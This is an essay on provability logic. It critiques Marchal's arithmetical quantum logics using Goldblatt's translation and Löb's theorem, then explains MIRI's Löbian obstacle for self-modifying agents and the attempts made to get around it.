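Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann founded quantum logic in the 1930s. It represents a proposition about a physical system by a subspace of a Hilbert space, the vector space in which quantum mechanics places the system's states. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "not" is the subspace at right angles, and "or" is the smallest subspace containing both. As a result, "A and (B or C)" can be true when "(A and B) or (A and C)" is false. For example, if an electron's spin is up along the vertical axis, "up and (left or right)" is true, because "left or right" along the horizontal axis is true of every state. But "(up and left) or (up and right)" is false, because no state is both up and left, or both up and right.

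In 1974 Robert Goldblatt connected a minimal version of this logic with a standard modal logic called B. Besides the usual rules, including necessitation, B has the axioms □p → p and p → □◇p. Its models consist of worlds joined by a symmetric relation, which can be read as holding between quantum states that are not at right angles. Goldblatt translated formulas of minimal quantum logic into B by replacing each letter p with □◇p and each negation ¬A with □¬A′, where A′ is the translation of A, and leaving "and" unchanged. He showed that minimal quantum logic proves a formula exactly when B proves its translation.

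Minimal quantum logic assumes very little about quantum mechanics. All its theorems also hold in classical logic, so a machine whose logic agreed with it would agree equally well with classical physics. The subspaces of a Hilbert space also satisfy a stronger law, orthomodularity: if A implies B, then B is equivalent to "A, or B and not A". But classical logic obeys this law too. To single out quantum mechanics, Marchal would have to show that the machine's logic breaks the classical laws that quantum mechanics breaks and keeps the others.

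Marchal holds that p → ■◆p for propositional letters, along with ■p → p and the usual distribution axiom, is enough to apply the translation and get "reasonable arithmetical quantum logics". The translation can be applied, but Goldblatt's theorem does not carry over to the result. B has p → □◇p for every formula and necessitation as a rule, and Marchal's logic, Z1*, has neither. Necessitation fails because Z1* proves ■⊤ but not ■■⊤, which would require the machine to prove its own consistency.

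This isn't a technicality that some better proof might get around. Take the sentence 0 = 1, which is a Σ1 sentence, though a false one, and write it as ⊥. ◆⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, so the translation of ⊥ is ■□⊥. This is false for a sound machine, because such a machine does not prove that it is inconsistent. So far, so good. But the translation of ¬⊥ is ■¬■□⊥, and for that to be true the machine would have to prove

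□□⊥ → □⊥.

By Löb's theorem, with p as □⊥, it would then prove □⊥, which is false. So the translation of "0 = 1 is not the case" is also false.

The same argument works for every negation. If the machine were consistent but proved □⊥, the translation A′ of any formula A would be true. To prove ¬A′, the machine would therefore have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which Löb's theorem rules out. Every theorem of minimal quantum logic, when written with only "not" and "and", is a negation or a conjunction of negations, so none of them, including ¬(p ∧ ¬p), has a true translation in Z1*.

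Comparing pairs of formulas instead, to see whether the translation of a premise implies the translation of its conclusion, doesn't help much. In quantum logic p implies ¬¬p, but when p is 0 = 0, the translated premise is true and the translated conclusion is false.

Marchal also applies the translation to □p ∧ p and □p ∧ ◇p ∧ p. The added conjunct p prevents this particular failure, and ¬⊥ comes out true. But with the box redefined to match, these versions also guarantee p → ■◆p only for sentence letters, so Goldblatt's theorem can't be applied to them either. Marchal also describes □p ∧ ◇p, rather than either of these versions, as the literal translation of the informal argument's conclusion.

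### Open problems and Vandenbussche's solution

Marchal's 2004 paper leaves open whether the arithmetical quantum logics are orthomodular, modular (a stronger condition) or something else, and whether they violate Bell's inequality. He conjectures that these logics can define a quantum computer. Some formulas in the logics that include ◇p are true but unprovable, and he interprets them as describing sensations that the machine has but cannot communicate.

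One problem from Marchal's thesis has since been solved by Eric Vandenbussche. Solovay's theorems make the logics decidable, but they do not supply a short list of axioms for each. When Knight (2013), in *The 12 systems*, asked Marchal where to find the axioms, Marchal answered that Vandenbussche had found finite lists in 2005 for the logics based on □p ∧ ◇p. The idea is that the new box still determines the old one:

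□A ↔ (■A ∨ ◆⊥)

□A is equivalent to ■A ∨ ◆⊥. If the machine is consistent, ◆⊥ is false and □A coincides with ■A. If it is inconsistent, □A and ◆⊥ are both true. One can therefore rewrite the axioms of G in terms of ■. The method does not extend to □p ∧ ◇p ∧ p, for which Marchal still had no finite list of axioms in 2014.

IRIDIA lists Vandenbussche's work as an unpublished manuscript. In *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics*, Marchal (2015) announced that his new journal article explained the solution for the first time and stated the remaining problems. The solution is an improvement because it specifies the logics exactly, but it does not bring them closer to quantum mechanics. In the article's abstract, Marchal (2015) still writes that the comparison with quantum logic leads to "a series of open problems".

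Knight also noticed that necessitation fails, and remarked that the usual possible-worlds models therefore don't apply to these logics. Marchal welcomed the failure because he expects the computations near a given state to form something more like a continuum than a set of separate worlds. That may be a good reason to want other models, but it doesn't provide a substitute for Goldblatt's theorem.

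### Prediction and testing

Few people have published assessments of the derivation. Standish's is the most detailed I know of, though he is close to Marchal's work, having translated *The Amoeba's Secret* with Kim Jones. Apart from Marchal's own work and Vandenbussche's manuscript, IRIDIA's publication list has only three short pieces, one of them by Jean-Paul Delahaye in the popular magazine *Pour la Science*. Most of the criticism is on internet forums.

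Grayson (2020), in *My view of Bruno's theory*, stated the most common complaint: "It predicts everything, so it predicts nothing." Marchal replied that the theory does exclude things, including Newtonian physics, and that it led him to the many histories of quantum mechanics. He has a point, because a program that runs everything doesn't make everything equally likely. But his reply depends on the measure, and without one the theory can't predict which continuations are likely.

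Grayson's more specific objection is harder to answer. If all computations exist, they include computations with every value of the constant G in Newton's law of gravity, and he doubted that logic and arithmetic could determine the value we observe. (A dimensionless constant would make a fairer test, since the value of G depends on the choice of units.) Marchal replied that comp leads to a single physics and determines its laws entirely.

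Marchal can avoid some demands of this kind by separating physics, which is the same for every possible observer, from "geography", which includes facts such as the moon's existence. He draws this distinction in *The Amoeba's Secret*. Comp need not predict the strength of gravity if it is geography. If it is physics, someone has to derive it, and the logics above contain no quantities from which to derive a number.

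Brent Meeker raised a related worry in Grayson's thread. He argued that a good theory should fit with other good theories, apply broadly, and make precise, unambiguous predictions. If we ask only for "explanatory power", then "God did it" and "It's all simulated inside arithmetic" both explain everything perfectly. Marchal can't dismiss this standard, because he said in the same thread that "an explanation which cannot make predictions is a poor explanation".

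In June 2019 another contributor to the everything-list asked Marchal to produce a worked test of Bell's inequality, and not just to recover what physicists already knew. Marchal offered a simple version of the inequality:

(A ∧ B) → ((A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C))

This is a classical tautology, since C is either true or false. It can fail in quantum logic, as in the electron example when A and B are both "up" and C is "left". So it tests the distributive law more than the correlations between distant particles for which Bell's work is famous. Marchal expected the machine's logic to violate it too, but said the nested boxes made the question intractable for his theorem prover. He thought this was not a bad sign, because perhaps quantum tautologies *should* be tractable only on a quantum computer. Vandenbussche was working on a faster prover when he died.

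For □p ∧ ◇p, however, we can settle the question by hand, using the calculation with 0 = 1. Let A and B both be 0 = 0, and let C be 0 = 1. The translations of A and B are true, while those of C and ¬C are both false. The left side of the inequality is therefore true and the right side false, whether we keep "or" as it is or define it from "not" and "and" before translating. So Z1* violates the inequality, but in a case where quantum logic obeys it, because in quantum logic ¬C is certain if C is impossible, and so "B and not C" holds.

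Marchal said in the same 2019 exchange that too large a departure from quantum logic would be a reason to doubt comp. This result wouldn't make me doubt it, because the mistake may well be reading □p ∧ ◇p as probability one. The calculation also doesn't test the two versions that include a bare p.

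## MIRI's Löbian obstacle and how it differs

A Löbian machine cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. This matters little if the machine only prints theorems, but it causes a problem for a program that acts on its theorems and has to decide whether to hand its work over to another program.

MIRI came to this problem by studying AI systems that rewrite themselves. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein explains that an AI as good as people at AI research might improve itself repeatedly, and its designers would want its goals to survive every rewrite. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drafted *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

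### A parent and its successor

Suppose a program runs a waterworks and takes an action only if it has found a proof that the action is safe in a system T, which is Peano arithmetic plus a description of the waterworks. S(b) means "action b is safe", and □ means "provable in T".

This program, the parent, has written a faster program to replace it. The successor follows the same rule and takes action b only if T proves S(b). Switching over to the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that everything the successor does will be safe. It could work out each of the successor's actions in advance and check them one by one, but then it would hardly need a successor, whose job is to find actions the parent has not thought of. So the parent has to argue in general terms:

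1. If the successor takes b, then □S(b).
2. □S(b) → S(b).
3. Therefore, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is the obstacle because, by Löb's theorem, T proves it only for actions b that T already proves safe.

Suppose that opening a certain valve, v, would flood the town, and that T proves this and therefore proves ¬S(v). If T is consistent, it does not also prove S(v), and the successor will leave the valve alone. But the parent cannot prove even this from the successor's rule. Since T proves ¬S(v), line 2 for v amounts to ¬□S(v), which means T does not prove the valve safe to open. An inconsistent system proves everything, so ¬□S(v) implies that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem T cannot prove that. The parent could add an explicit ban on opening the valve, but it can't ban harmful actions it hasn't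 thought of.

Under Löb's theorem, the parent can still rely on a proof it can see. If the successor sent back every proof for checking, the parent could repeat the steps and reach S(b) for itself. But the parent can't approve, in advance, proofs that nobody has found yet. The same difficulty arises if the successor is an exact copy of the parent or the parent's own future self.

### How a chain of three runs out

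The obvious repair is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be T, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves p, then p" for every sentence p. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way. If T₀ is sound, so are T₁ and T₂.

An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T₁, because line 2 of the argument is now an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses T₀. But the agent that uses T₀ cannot approve another agent that uses T₀, so the chain ends.

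The chain of successors can continue if the agents use weaker theories of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves the soundness of each fragment of itself that limits induction to formulas of some fixed complexity, so the last agent could approve a successor that uses such a fragment. But each generation could then prove less than the one before, whereas self-improvement is meant to make agents more capable.

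Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays the end of the line. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can have a line of a hundred successors, the last of which uses T₀. Logicians can also combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single system, and an agent that uses it can approve a successor that uses any one of them. But the agent has to pick a particular one, say the millionth, and from there the line has a million steps left. Logicians can extend the tower much further by numbering the levels with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line still ends.

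### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to keep the chain going. One reverses the chain, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. In its simplest form this is inconsistent, because T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁, so in trusting T₁ it also trusts itself. They therefore made the nth system trust its successor only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF.

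Assuming ZF is consistent, each system can prove this condition for any particular number, but not for all numbers at once, as the argument about raising the indices requires. However, T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every number, so it proves that ZF is inconsistent. This is an undesirable belief for an agent whose reasoning is supposed to be reliable.

The other method, "parametric polymorphism", uses a constant k whose value is unknown within the system. A proof that an action is safe for k steps guarantees only k − 1 steps, and only if k is positive. We can make k as large as we like from outside the system, so the line of agents can be as long as we like. But it is unclear what k would mean to an agent that held these beliefs. The abstract in Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes the underlying puzzles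 as "only partially addressed" by such methods.

Others have changed what the agent believes or what it may do. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a predicate for "assertible" to arithmetic. This lets one agent accept another's judgement about a particular action, but not endorse all its future judgements at once. Weaver therefore suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The precaution is sensible, but it rules out much of what the first agent was meant to delegate.

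*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief until Löb's theorem no longer follows. Its main axiom is that an agent which believes p does not also believe ¬p, or □p → ◇p, where □ means belief. A Löbian machine cannot prove this about its own provability, because it would then prove its own consistency. The proposal therefore describes a different kind of believer, which may well be more like a person, and does not solve the waterworks program's problem.

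Another option is to settle for beliefs that the agent can later withdraw. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that revises its estimate of a quantity as it receives new arguments. Such an estimator trusts itself if it changes its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even before seeing the argument. The paper describes this as plausible, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, but does not construct such an estimator.

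### Expected utility in place of proof

The most developed recent attempt, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), drops the requirement of proof. It credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its agents maximise expected utility, and one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The agents follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

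In one version of that theory, the agent uses a single calculation to choose a policy that specifies its response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never gains by modifying itself. This theorem is easy to prove, but they don't find it very satisfying because the agent has no later decision to trust. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

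The older version of the theory chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can leave an agent with a worse outcome than it could have had. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and we erase its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, even though pressing green both times pays more. An agent like this would have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that such problems do not arise.

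The theorem also allows only modifications that fix a single later response. The proof is roughly that you can't force your later self to give a better response than the best one, and you already expect it to choose that one, so you gain nothing by forcing it.

This reasoning requires the agent to value a later choice as highly as it would if it already knew which option was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The assumption plays much the same role as □S(b) → S(b) did at the waterworks, since each amounts to assuming that the later reasoning will be correct. A consistent T could not prove that about itself. It is still an open question whether an agent with limited computing time could satisfy the probabilistic assumption. Demski and colleagues call their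 results "mathematical sketches" and end with conjectures about what a more realistic theorem would need.

### Payor's small result

James Payor returned to proofs in 2025 and changed what the parent has to prove. In *Working through a small tiling result*, each program answers whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. The goal is for every program in the line of successors to take the chocolate.

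Here, a program is good if every possible line of successors that starts with it takes the chocolate. A program that accepts Y as a successor whenever T proves Y good cannot prove itself good. To do so, it would have to prove "if T proves Y good, then Y is good" for every Y, including a Y that refuses the chocolate. This fails for the reason given in the flood valve example.

Payor therefore uses another property, which we can call good*. A program is good* if it takes the chocolate and if, for each successor it accepts, T *proves* that this successor is good*. (The definition is circular, but the property recurs only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma can supply it.) Now take a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves Y good*. To show that this program is good*, we need only

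□(Y is good*) → □(Y is good*),

which is a tautology. Payor describes the result as an agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions.

The "and" in the definition is essential. If a program counted as good* when it takes the chocolate *or* T proves it good*, then "if T proves Y good*, Y is good*" would hold by definition. Every program would then be good* by Löb's theorem, including those that refuse the chocolate.

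The parent still cannot prove that the whole line will take the chocolate, because that would require T's soundness at each step. But the line will take it if T is in fact sound, so the designers have to trust T, but the parent doesn't have to. That may be enough in practice, though Payor calls the method brittle and says that the idea is not new. For example, the method fails for a program that accepts Y when T proves that *T proves* Y good. If Y refuses the chocolate, this program needs □□⊥ → □⊥, the same formula that made Marchal's translation of negation fail.

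### Whether the obstacle is real

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, argues that the difficulty comes from treating an agent as only a formal system. Symbols have no meaning until something connects them with the world, and no logic can guarantee that its rules preserve truth under that connection. Every agent, including every person, therefore has to believe without proof that its reasoning is sound. An agent that believes this about its own proofs can believe it about the same kind of proof from anyone else. In later discussion, the author added that any definition of trust that prevents an agent from trusting itself must be faulty.

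A critic in the comments asked what the agent would do differently. If the belief in soundness never affects which successors the agent approves, the agent behaves as before and the original argument still applies. If it does, the agent is in effect using a stronger system, made up of the old logic plus the belief that the old logic is sound. It can now trust agents that use only the old logic, but not agents that share its extra belief, so it still can't trust a copy of itself.

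The critic is right that people rely on reasoning they haven't proved sound, but that doesn't give a program a rule for approving successors. The definition of trust also seems reasonable, since it requires only that the parent can justify handing over the waterworks. If the parent can't justify handing them over to its own copy, the natural conclusion is that the agent is badly designed.

One early commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement also doubted that the work would matter in practice, since there might be something like 10¹⁰ equally likely models of a future AI and work on any one of them would probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start with some precise model, even if the model's main use is to show what it leaves out. He agreed that the paper is very far from describing how a realistic AI would work, but argued by analogy that someone who could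 not say how to play perfect chess even with infinite computing power would not be ready to build a chess computer.

The comparison helps only if a realistic AI would face something like the parent's problem. Fallenstein thinks it would. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times and we want a 99% chance that its goals survive, a risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite is low enough, but one in a million is far too high. Experiments cannot establish such a low risk, especially for behaviour in situations that nobody can yet simulate, and Fallenstein knows of no way to establish it except formally verified proof. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, said that he would rather use a martingale, a statistical process whose failures are correlated, so that the total risk can stay small over a very long run. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow somewhat larger risks at some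 steps, but thought that most steps would still need extreme confidence.

The need for such proof therefore depends largely on the assumption that the AI will rewrite itself a billion times. An AI that changed itself a few dozen times, with people testing each version, would not need nearly so high a standard of proof, and the obstacle might never come up. Even with a billion rewrites, a proof could use a mistaken definition of safety, and every successor would inherit the mistake. Fallenstein did not expect the theorems to apply directly to a future design, and hoped only that they would lead to insights that lead to others.

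### The same gap, with different questions

If T is consistent, the part of the parent that searches for proofs is a Löbian machine in Marchal's sense. The step missing from its proof, □S(b) → S(b), is an instance of the axiom □p → p, which G* has and G does not, so in Marchal's vocabulary the successor's reliability belongs to the parent's theology.

Marchal also described the tower of systems seven years before the tiling paper. In the January 2006 post that introduced the arithmetical reading of Plotinus, he wrote that a stronger machine can prove the theology of a weaker one. T₁ does this for T₀ because it adds axioms for T₀'s soundness, from which the rest of T₀'s G* follows. But proving T₁'s own theology requires T₂. Marchal added that a machine can even prove its own theology, "but then without conveying any persuasion". He presumably meant that a machine that proves its own consistency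 is inconsistent, so its proof is no reason to believe anything.

Marchal considers the levels of this tower above his machine, whereas MIRI's agents have to move down a level with each successor. He stipulates that his machine is correct and asks what it can prove about itself. It cannot prove its own soundness, which he treats as a kind of modesty. (*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* traces that word to Smullyan, while Marchal credits it to Parikh.) MIRI wants a rule for deciding what to do, and the same limitation makes a parent agent reject a successor that is just as reliable. The terms "Löbian machine" and "Löbian obstacle" both come from Löb's theorem, so the shared word is no evidence that either side borrowed from the other.

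Marchal's knower, □p ∧ p, does not solve MIRI's problem. The parent can at once approve a successor that takes b only if T proves b safe *and b is safe*, because (□S(b) ∧ S(b)) → S(b) is a tautology. But the successor can check whether b is safe only by looking for a proof, so we can program only the proof search. If T is sound, the search and the rule allow the same actions. The parent would have to prove that they do, however, and the equivalence of □p and □p ∧ p is another formula that belongs to G* but not to G.

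The tiling results don't support Marchal's interpretations either. His machine has no successor to approve, and a theorem about when one agent should leave another unmodified has no bearing on whether □p ∧ p describes a person or whether □p ∧ ◇p describes a probability.
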